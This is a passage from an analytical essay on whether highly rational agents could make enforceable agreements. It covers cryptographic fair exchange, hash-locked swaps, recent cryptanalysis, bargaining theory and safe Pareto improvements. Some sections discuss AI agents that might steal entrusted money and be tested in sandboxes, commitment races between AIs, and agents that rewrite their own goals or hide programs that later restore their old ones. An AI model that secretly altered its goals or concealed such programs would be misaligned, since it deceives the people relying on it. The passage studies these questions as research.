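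The last row requires everyone to agree on who owns which key, and even the first row requires that the parties can count one another. If Bo can pose as 34 of the 100 parties, he breaks the bound on his own. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical defence against this because software agents can multiply identities more easily than people can. Post-humans would therefore need a way to decide who counts as one party before they could rely on these results.

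### Why two parties can't swap fairly

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin's protocol could deter Ann from stopping early because Bo could punish her in the game they still had to play. In a one-off swap, he has no later chance to punish her.

Suppose Ann and Bo want to exchange two digital files by sending messages in turn. At the start neither can reconstruct the other's file, and at the end both can. Since the messages arrive one at a time, one party, say Bo, can reconstruct the other's file first. If he then stops sending messages, he has Ann's file and she doesn't have his. Sending messages simultaneously doesn't help, because Bo can send nonsense in the round when Ann sends what he needs.

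Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner (1999) turned this into a general proof that two parties, however clever, can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. They showed that a method for guaranteeing a fair exchange would also let computers reach agreement under conditions where other researchers had already proved agreement impossible.

Richard Cleve (1986) had found a similar limit for coin tosses. In Ann's toss by hash, she learns the result as soon as Bo guesses, and if she has lost she can refuse to open her commitment. Bo could count her refusal as a loss for her, but then he would win whenever her connection failed. Building up the result gradually over many rounds can reduce the advantage of quitting but can't remove it. Cleve proved that in any two-party protocol with r rounds, one party can shift the odds by an amount at least proportional to 1/r by stopping at the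 right moment.

Ann and Bo could similarly limit their losses by cutting each file into 100 parts and swapping one part at a time, so that neither risks more than one part. But neither has a reason to send the last part, and if both know this in advance, the reasoning that undermined cooperation over 1,000 rounds applies here too.

### An arbitrator called only in a dispute

If a third party is unavoidable, it can at least stay out of most exchanges. N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner (1997) designed protocols that they called optimistic, because the parties call on the third party only when something goes wrong. With Carla as the third party, a swap runs like this:

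1. Ann sends Bo a signed statement of what she will give and what she expects in return.
2. Bo sends back a signed acceptance.
3. Ann sends her item.
4. Bo sends his.

If Bo stops after step 3, Ann takes the signed statements and her own item to Carla. Carla's options depend on the goods. If Bo owed Ann a receipt, Carla can issue a certificate that counts as one. If Ann had sent a payment that a bank can cancel, Carla can have the bank cancel it. For other goods, Carla can only certify that Ann kept her side of the deal, and Ann must take that certification to a court.

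Asokan, Waidner and Shoup (1998) closed this gap for signatures on contracts. Bo first sends Ann his signature in an encrypted form that only Carla can open, along with a proof that it is genuine. Ann then sends her signature, and if Bo doesn't reply with his unencrypted signature, Carla decrypts the one Ann already has. Bo gains nothing by stopping, so if he is rational and his connection works, they never need to contact Carla.

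This comes close to the local arbitrator in the strong claim. Carla still has no police, but she can enforce the deal because she can decrypt the signature Bo has already handed over. She must be honest, since Ann could bribe her to decrypt it before Ann has sent her own signature. Ann and Bo can guard against this by dividing Carla's key among several arbitrators, so that most of them must agree before a signature can be decrypted. They cannot use the method for Bo's month of work, which he cannot encrypt and hand over in advance.

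### Deposits and a hash-locked swap

A deposit can cover promises that the parties can't encrypt. If Ann and Bo each give 3 to a program that returns it only to those who cooperate, they face the certain penalty that made cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues (2014) used deposits in the digital currency Bitcoin to deal with Cleve's problem. In their lottery, a player who sees that they have lost can still stop early by refusing to open a commitment, but then forfeits a deposit to the others.

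The deposit has to exceed whatever Bo could gain by cheating. Sun and colleagues point out that systems that rely on monitoring and penalties do badly when a rare betrayal can bring an enormous gain, and they cite incidents in which this imbalance led to losses of $20 million. Ann could ask for a deposit larger than any possible gain from cheating, but Bo might not own that much, and he can't use the money while the program holds it.

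Some swaps need no extra deposit because the goods being traded can serve as one. Suppose Ann has a coin on one shared ledger and Bo has 20 tokens on another. A shared ledger is a record of who owns what, kept by many computers that check one another. Ann and Bo can trade with a hash lock, which releases an item to whoever reveals the secret behind a given hash.

1. Ann picks a long random secret s and computes its hash, h.
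2. She locks her coin on the first ledger. Bo can take it within 48 hours by publishing a number whose hash is h. After that it returns to Ann.
3. Bo sees the lock and copies h, though he doesn't know s. He locks his 20 tokens on the second ledger. Ann can take them within 24 hours by publishing a number whose hash is h. After that they return to Bo.
4. Ann publishes s and takes the tokens.
5. Bo reads s on the second ledger and uses it to take the coin on the first.

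If Bo never locks his tokens, Ann gets her coin back after 48 hours. If Ann never publishes s, both get their property back. Bo's deadline has to be later than Ann's, because otherwise she could take the tokens at the last second and leave him no time to claim the coin.

Ann does have an advantage, because she can wait to see how prices move. Suppose the coin and the tokens are both worth 100 when they agree, and by the time Ann must decide, the tokens are equally likely to be worth 110 or 90. At 110 she completes the swap and gains 10, and at 90 she lets it expire and loses nothing, so on average she gains 5 at Bo's expense. She would complete the swap at either price if letting it expire meant forfeiting a deposit of more than 10 to Bo.

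This does not contradict Pagnia and Gärtner, because the two ledgers serve as the third party. They hold the goods, keep the time, and prevent Ann from using s without showing it to Bo.

### Is the shared ledger an authority?

On a large ledger, thousands of computers may check every entry, but at any moment one operator, called a block producer, decides which transactions to add next and in what order. Suppose Ann sends an order to buy a token for up to 105 when the price is 100. A producer who sees the order can buy the token for 100 first and sell it to her for 105. Sun and colleagues call such profits maximal extractable value, and treat producers as mediators who exploit what they learn from everyone else's plans. A producer could also hold back Bo's claim in step 5. One dishonest producer can only delay the claim briefly, since another will add it, but enough of them together could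 hold it back until his 48 hours run out, and he could lose the coin.

The producers' collective power showed in 2016, after an attacker exploited a mistake in a smart contract on the Ethereum ledger and drained about 3.6 million units of its currency, worth tens of millions of dollars. The program had worked as written, but most of Ethereum's users and operators agreed to change the ledger and return the money. A minority refused and kept using the unchanged version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

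Ethereum was still not a central authority, because nobody had to join and the dissenters could keep their own version. But it was a trusted third party whose operators could overrule a contract when enough of them wanted to. The attacker could not escape the ruling by moving the money to another ledger, although the unchanged version still recorded it as the attacker's. For depositors, a ledger is more like a court whose jurisdiction they accepted in advance than a neutral machine. If nearly everyone kept their property on the same ledger, refusing to join might no longer be a real choice.

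### Agents who can break any cipher

Most of these methods rely on problems that would take too much computation to solve. The claim about post-humans assumes logically omniscient agents, for whom no calculation takes time or computing power. Since Bo's public key determines his private key, an omniscient agent would know the private key as soon as it saw the public one.

Such an agent could forge any signature that others check with a public key. In the hash-locked swap, Bo would know a number that fits h as soon as Ann locked her coin, and could take the coin without locking anything himself. Commitments between two parties would fail too. If Ann's hash fitted heads with one random number and tails with another, she would know both numbers and could open the commitment either way. If the hash fitted only heads or only tails, Bo would know which.

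Knowing all of mathematics doesn't reveal a secret that depends on missing information. Suppose Ann and Bo have met and agreed on a random key from 0 to 99, which happens to be 71. To send the number 20, Ann adds the key, keeps the last two digits of the sum, and sends 91. Even an eavesdropper who knows every theorem can't work out the message from 91, because each message from 0 to 99 fits exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. Cryptographers call such methods information-theoretic. They can do some of the jobs of methods that rely on hard computations, but they require more of the parties, such as agreeing on a key in advance.

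| Job | Usual method | What would remain for omniscient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets | Public-key encryption | Random keys as long as the messages, which the parties share beforehand or create with quantum signals |
| Witnessing agreement | Digital signatures | Codes that only people who received secret keys in advance can check |
| Keeping a sealed envelope | A hash | Dividing the secret among several people, most of them honest |
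| Computing on private inputs | Cryptography between two or more parties | Division into random parts, as with the savings, if enough of the parties are honest (more than two-thirds with private messages alone) |

The two-thirds in the last row comes from the earlier bound n > 3k + 3t, and the relaxations that depended on cryptography no longer apply. Ordinary agents can often manage with two parties and an agreed list of keys. Perfect reasoners who can only send private messages would need at least four parties, even if only one might cheat. Public announcements, or known utilities and a way to punish, would reduce that to three. Two parties would not be enough under any of these conditions, so perfect reasoners would rely more on outsiders than we do.

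Logically omniscient agents would need to prove less to one another. Ann would not need a zero-knowledge proof that a map has a valid colouring, because she would already know every valid colouring. But she would still not know which program Bo was running, and she would have lost most of the tools for checking this remotely.

A defender of the claim could drop the assumption of omniscience and suppose only that post-humans reason much better than people. Cryptography might then still work. If the best attack on a cipher is to try every key, each extra bit of key length doubles the attacker's work, so ten more bits offset an opponent who is 1,000 times faster. This works only if no shortcut exists, and better reasoners are more likely to find one. The defender would also have to accept that the agents are not fully coherent, since they would sometimes fail to see what follows from what they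 know. This seems the better version of the claim, but its cryptography depends on unproven assumptions.

### How secure the assumptions look now

For many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that how hard these problems are remains an open question. Proving that they are hard would also settle whether P = NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow believes the answer is no and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he accepts that an efficient algorithm showing P = NP would end cryptography as we know it, though he would welcome one for its other uses.

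In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables can be true. The hypothesis was that for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on the hardest formulas with n variables. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm needs only about

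2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden by the O and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to n/2 only when the formula has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use for such formulas.

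The refutation leaves P versus NP open, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. It doesn't break any cipher in use. Most cryptography never relied on the hypothesis, and the widely used RSA system has survived for decades because users chose longer keys, even though attacks on it were already faster than exponential.

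It has still led to new attacks in theory. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo), a Slovak news report, says researchers in Bochum used it to find an attack that takes less than exponential time on elliptic curves, which most ledgers use for signatures. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer Nigel Smart's direction, derives similar attacks on some lattice problems, the basis of newer encryption standards. The paper claims no practical attack, because the new method would outperform existing ones only at astronomical problem sizes.

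The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December may matter more in practice. While testing unreleased models, the two companies separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there and affect every correct implementation. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

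Outsiders disagree about what the companies broke. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning issued three days earlier that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency had told operators to look for those curves in their systems but did not list RSA. Hurst replies that the agency already preferred RSA and larger curves in its earlier guidance, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

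Hurst is right that the public wording doesn't settle this. But Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures both rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if Valsorda is right, whoever has the attack might eventually be able to forge an owner's signature and take a deposit without breaking any contract. Until more is public, anyone who secures a long-term agreement with such signatures should plan for that possibility.

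The replacement standards look safe for now. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind behind NIST's main new standards, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to carry it out against the smallest versions of those standards. The attack does show that security would grow much more slowly than people had believed if designers enlarged the lattices in a certain way. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported a more damaging attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

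Together, these results suggest that greater intelligence alone would not make contracts unbreakable. The December weaknesses went unnoticed until AI systems could find them, and at first only two companies and the governments they briefed knew what the weaknesses were. If post-humans differed in ability, the best mathematician among them might be able to read everyone's messages and forge everyone's signatures, and would have no duty to disclose it.

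Long agreements are the most exposed. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists. A forger who breaks an old signature scheme can produce a contract that Bo appears to have signed decades ago. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and building systems in which users can quickly replace a broken scheme. Ann and Bo can replace the scheme used for a private contract by signing the contract again with a newer one. Users of a shared ledger also have to agree on a date after which old signatures are no longer valid, and on what happens to the deposits of owners who haven't switched by then.

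## Can rational agents agree on terms without costly threats?

Suppose Ann and Bo can sign a contract that nobody can break or forge. They still have to agree on its terms. Many terms would leave both better off than no contract, but they disagree about which are best.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for choosing. Let d_A and d_B be the utilities that Ann and Bo get if they fail to agree, and u_A and u_B their utilities under a given agreement. Nash's rule picks the agreement with the largest product

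(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B).

Nash proved that only this rule meets all four of the following conditions. It never picks an agreement if both parties would prefer another. It gives the same to parties in identical positions. Its result does not depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility. Removing an agreement that it would not have picked does not change the result.

Suppose Ann and Bo have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. If utility is proportional to money for both, the rule gives each $50. If Ann instead dislikes risk, so that x dollars are worth √x to her, the product √x · (100 − x) is largest when x is 33⅓. She then gets about $33 and Bo gets about $67.

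Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's fourth condition with one that looks just as reasonable: improving one party's options should never leave that party worse off. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, and Ann gets about $38. If Ann insists on this rule and Bo insists on Nash's, their demands total $105, so there is no deal. Perfect reasoners would know exactly what each rule implies, but they couldn't choose between the rules from that knowledge alone.

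Nash's rule also rewards threats. Suppose again that utility is proportional to money, and that Bo can make a failure to agree cost Ann $20 and himself $5. The product is now (x + 20)(105 − x), which is largest when Ann gets $42.50. As long as Ann believes the threat, Bo gains $7.50 without carrying it out.

### What sharing information would do

The claim about post-humans is partly that they share information and so do not quarrel over facts. They might not even need to share their evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have a common prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal.

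To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability of rain is p and Bo's is q. Their common knowledge leaves open a set of possibilities. Whatever Ann may have observed within that set, her probability of rain is p, so the probability of rain over the whole set, according to the common prior, is also p. The same argument for Bo shows that this probability is q, so p and q are equal.

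Suppose Ann wants to sell Bo a mine, and both initially think it has a 50% chance of being rich. Each then privately runs a test that is right two-thirds of the time. Ann's result is good, so her probability rises to 2/3, and Bo's is bad, so his falls to 1/3. If they honestly tell each other these probabilities, each can work out the other's result, and both return to 1/2.

But Ann is the seller, so she wants to announce 2/3 whatever her test showed. Bo knows this and learns nothing from her announcement. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply here because Ann's real probability is not common knowledge. It also doesn't apply to agents who began with different priors.

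Making agents unable to lie can force them to reveal information, because others treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling. It often helps both sides, but *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example where it does not. An agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves if it knows the castle is strong, destroys the castle if it knows it is weak, and raids the fields outside if it is unsure. If the defender can lie, the attacker ignores its statements and raids the fields. A defender that can't lie will say so when its castle is strong, so silence reveals a weak one. If the defender loses 10 from a raid and 100 from the castle's destruction, being unable to lie raises its average loss from 10 to 50.

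### The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem

Ann may also be unsure how much Bo minds doing the work she wants. Suppose she would pay at most v for it and he would accept no less than c. Each knows only their own number and that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever v is greater than c, which would give them a combined average gain of 1/6.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no arrangement can achieve this if Ann and Bo may each misreport their number, either may walk away, and no outsider puts in money. In the best possible arrangement, they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The probability density of a gap g between v and c is 1 − g, so their average gain is

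∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which is 9/64.

That is 27/32 of the possible 1/6, or about 84%. They miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but the missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Ann and Bo each write down a price, and if hers is at least as high as his, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, Ann writes (2/3)v + 1/12 and Bo writes (2/3)c + 1/4, where v is what the work is worth to her and c is what it costs him. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.5, she offers about 0.48, he asks about 0.58, and they miss a trade with a joint gain of 0.1. Ann offers less than the work is worth to her and Bo asks for more than it costs him because each wants a better deal, and neither could expect to do better by being more honest.

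An outsider could give Ann and Bo a reason to report honestly by charging Ann only c and paying Bo v whenever they trade. Each person's report would then affect whether they trade but not the price that person pays or receives. However, the outsider would lose v − c on every trade, the full gain from the trade.

Greater intelligence would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect reasoners. It would help if Ann and Bo could prove what their numbers were.

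### Why rational parties fight

Private information can do more damage when the alternative to a deal is war. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would ever fight. War is destructive, so there should be some peaceful division that both sides prefer. His main answers were that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they may be unable to commit to a deal. For example, a country that expects to be stronger next year can't credibly promise not to demand more then, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

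To see how private information leads to war, suppose Ann and Bo lead countries that both want a territory worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. Bo would win with probability 0.7 if his army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is therefore worth 0.6 to a strong Bo and 0.2 to a weak one, and he will accept any share at least that large. Ann thinks his army is equally likely to be strong or weak.

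If she offers 0.6, Bo always accepts and she keeps 0.4. If she offers 0.2, a weak Bo accepts and she keeps 0.8, while a strong Bo fights and leaves her with an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The low offer is worth 0.5 on average, so she makes it, even though it leads to war half the time. She would make it whenever she thought the chance of a strong Bo was below two-thirds.

If Bo's army is strong, he might invite inspectors to see it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a model in which this fails because the inspectors would also discover his weak point, and Ann could then make a sneak attack on it. Bo keeps the inspectors out because, even if the inspection persuaded Ann to offer 0.6, he would be no better off than if he had fought, and he would have exposed himself to the attack.

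### Revealing information conditionally

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each party use a device that reveals its private information only to parties whose devices will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed plan. Ann's device would bind her not to attack the weak point. The plan could give Bo 0.65 if he is strong and 0.25 if he is weak. Ann would then get 0.55 on average, and she and both types of Bo would do better than with the low offer.

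They proved that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each party, whatever its private information, at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These include every efficient outcome that meets this condition. For example, Ann and Bo could reveal v and c and trade at the midpoint whenever v exceeds c. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Ann and Bo can misreport their numbers.

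The result requires that nobody can disclose false information and that the parties have a common prior and a shared source of randomness they trust. In the basic version, a device must also recognise the exact devices it will cooperate with. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that, like Oesterheld's simulator, responds to what other programs do and cooperates outright with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this slightly, gaining at most about 0.1 if the highest payoff in the game is 5 and ε is 1%. Cooper and colleagues point out that these programs also need direct access to the probabilities with which the others choose their moves.

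An agent that shows Bo its program may reveal secrets stored in it before Bo has revealed anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the parties put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect one another and report only what the box allows, and the box erases its contents if any copy tries to send out more. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which generals inspect each other's bases, settle the outcome of the war, and then forget what they saw. An artificial agent could do this by running inside a chip that proves what code it ran and then erases its memory, though researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

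### Races to commit first

The commitments that let Bo reveal his weak point safely can also be used to make threats. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that someone can benefit from irrevocably committing to a strategy and using that commitment as a threat, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. If Bo commits to accepting no less than $60 of the $100, and Ann learns this before she has committed to anything, her best response is to take $40.

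Each therefore wants to commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) called this the commitment races problem. He feared that agents would commit before thinking carefully, because an agent that waits to learn what others have committed to can be pushed into giving way.

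*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) includes a game in which foresight can disadvantage an agent. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bo plays left | Bo plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann can't predict Bo, he plays left, which is better for him whatever she does. She plays down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she is certain to simulate him and respond to what she sees, he can play right, knowing she will play up, which gives her 1 and him 2. A logically omniscient Ann who had Bo's code could not avoid knowing what he would do.

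Simulation can also create trust. In another of their examples, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI whose maker might have told it to steal the money. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times out of six and the maker cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the maker gains $25,000.

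Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best response to what it sees, so their model leaves out threats that the simulator would be worse off carrying out. Smart contracts can make those threats credible. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a device that removes some of its owner's future moves. In the paper's simplest example, the owner's best contract commits the owner to a move that is infinitely bad for both parties unless the victim accepts an outcome worth 1 to the owner and −1 to the victim, so a rational victim accepts.

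The victim could deploy a contract that refuses to give in, but if the extortioner's contract comes first, it can punish the victim for choosing the wrong contract. Moving first is never a disadvantage in this model, because the first party can deploy an empty contract. Whoever orders the entries on a shared ledger therefore has an advantage.

Letting agents read each other's programs doesn't prevent clashes either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants choosing a meeting time for their owners, Ann and Bo. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bo, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bo, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants' programs choose different slots, both owners get 0. Suppose each assistant thinks the other's program will probably ask for its owner's favourite slot but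 give way to a program that never budges. Each then submits a program that never budges, so no meeting takes place and both owners get 0. Both assistants reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about what the other would submit.

Parties who can give way may still lose a lot by waiting for each other to do so first. Schlegel and Sun illustrate a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul with the sale of a rug that is worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The buyer offers $4,000, the seller asks for $10,000, and each suspects that the other might be too stubborn to ever give way. In equilibrium, each pretends to be stubborn and gives way at a random time. Since each is willing to give way at the start, neither can expect more than the $2,000 they would get by doing so. Together they expect $4,000 out of a possible $10,000 and lose the rest to delay.

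Schlegel and Sun show that a buyer who could keep forgetting how long the haggling had lasted might get the seller to concede at once. This ends the delay, but the buyer gets the rug for $4,000. In their example, only the buyer can forget.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

The stipulation that each agent has one utility function allows that function to change. Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial agent might change its own to bargain better. It would do so if other agents could at least partly observe the change, if it cared how they treated it, and if it expected a better result according to its old utility function.

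Their example is an agent that gives itself an enormous dislike of receiving less than $80 when two agents divide $100. An ordinary agent would probably let it have $80, but two agents with this dislike would get nothing from each other. Suppose agents must choose their utility functions before they know whom they will meet, and two ordinary agents split the money evenly. If a share s of agents give themselves the dislike, they average 80(1 − s) dollars, while ordinary agents average 50 − 30s. These averages are equal when s is 60%, at which point 36% of meetings end with nothing for either agent and both groups average $32, instead of the $50 all agents would average if none had the dislike.

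An agent could use the same ability to become more trustworthy, by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. But Miller and colleagues point out that this ability would weaken reputation, which long agreements depend on. An agent that had publicly cheated could rewrite itself to be honest and win back trust, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Ann would also have to worry that Bo had hidden a program that would later restore his old goals.

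An agent can approve of each change to its goals and still end up working against the goals it started with. In another of their examples, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each changes its goals to value both equally. Then a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their current goals the extra thumbtacks more than make up for the lost paperclips. The agent that originally wanted only paperclips now works to rid the universe of them. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that would be bad by its original goals, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

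### Safe Pareto improvements

The most promising response to these problems is to make disagreements less harmful, since agents may never agree on fair terms. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is guaranteed to do this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, and can send either an army or only an envoy. A country that sends an army against an envoy gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both send armies. The table gives the payoffs when both send armies or both send envoys.

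| | Both send armies | Both send envoys |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries tell their representatives to send only envoys, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise one country could send an army against the other's envoy. The representatives now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1 rather than −3.

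In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in sixteen. Each country's average payoff is 0.75 with armies and 1 with envoys. The countries can agree to switch from armies to envoys without knowing these figures, because each does at least as well with envoys whatever the representatives decide.

This assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other representative does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions seem reasonable for coherent agents. Finding a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

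Ann could also protect herself against threats with what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a surrogate goal. She would build a successor that cares slightly more about something new than about what she really values, so that anyone threatening it would target the new thing. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then try to hurt it by making green paperclips, which still advances its original goal. Two parties about to go to war could instead agree to simulate the war and honour the result.

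### Why agents might refuse

Bo might worry that if he agrees to make conflict harmless, Ann will demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem using programs that first work out what would happen by default. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults. In the meeting example, the programs could switch to slot 3 whenever they would have chosen different slots, so that Ann and Bo each get 1 instead of 0.

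DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. That minimum is 1 in the meeting example. In the division of $100 it is $0, because giving Bo all the money is also efficient. The guarantee can prevent a war that leaves both worse off than surrender, but it can't ensure that Ann gets a share. They also showed that parties can still get no more than this minimum.

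One assumption is that nobody will punish a party for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three worked, regards such assumptions as open to question. Bo can refuse to take part if Ann's demands depend on his taking part, but he first has to verify what she would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than reading what her program does now.

Safe improvements are also not available in every game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 moves per player. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method worked in about 6% of them. A newer method, which worked in about 46%, has the parties play a symbolic version of the game on paper, then choose real moves and pay each other according to the result. Of the improvements it found, 71%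 could benefit only one party. The other would lose nothing by agreeing, but would have no reason to agree unless it got something in return.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld can extend their approach to more games by bringing in an outsider. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The drivers first write down their choices. If both write "dare", they both swerve instead and each pays the outsider 12, which leaves each with the same −9. The outsider pays them in advance for the right to this total of 24. In the equilibrium where each driver dares one time in six, both write "dare" one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers share that sum whatever happens, so both are better off, provided that they can bind themselves to pay the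 outsider.

When several safe improvements exist, the parties again face a bargaining problem, though a smaller one, over which to choose. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, the two parties preferred different improvements about 8% of the time under the method with payments. If they can't agree on one, they play the original game.

Timing may be the hardest part. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that a hasty commitment, or a developer's rule against an AI ever changing its values, could make surrogate goals impossible. An agent racing to commit first has little time to look for a safe improvement before it commits to its demand.

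## Can a mathematical contract cover every case?

After Ann and Bo agree on terms, something may happen that the terms do not handle properly. Under the claim about post-humans, a local arbitrator would settle such cases. If perfectly rational parties could write a contract without gaps, they would not need the arbitrator.

Economists call a contract complete if it has no gaps. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, define such a contract as a rule f that gives, for every possible state of the world θ, an action f(θ) that the parties can carry out in that state. A program can meet this definition trivially by ending with "in all other cases, return the deposits". It is harder to write a program that always gives the action Ann and Bo would have wanted.

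A short contract can cover a huge number of cases. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, but "pay 2 for each yes" covers them all. Contracts have gaps for other reasons. Perhaps nobody described the event in advance. Ann and Bo may both see a fact that neither can prove to Carla, the arbitrator. Economists call a fact verifiable if someone can prove it to an arbitrator or a program. Or the contract may determine the answer, but finding it may take more calculation than the parties can carry out.

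If Ann were logically omniscient, she would know before signing, without having to calculate, what the terms implied in every case. Less perfect agents cannot always predict what a program will do, and one may see a loophole that the other missed. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) studies a seller who may be able to make a different product that still fits the contract's wording. Two logically omniscient parties would both see such a loophole and either close it or allow for it in the price. But logical omniscience would not let Ann prove to Carla what she and Bo had seen.

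### Investments that the other party can exploit

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that could be built next to a coal mine. The owners of the plant and the mine can sign a long-term contract for coal, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. Suppose ash turns out to be the problem ten years later. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant depends on this mine, so the mine's owners can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. The plant's owners can foresee this and may build halfway between several mines instead, even though transport will cost more. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

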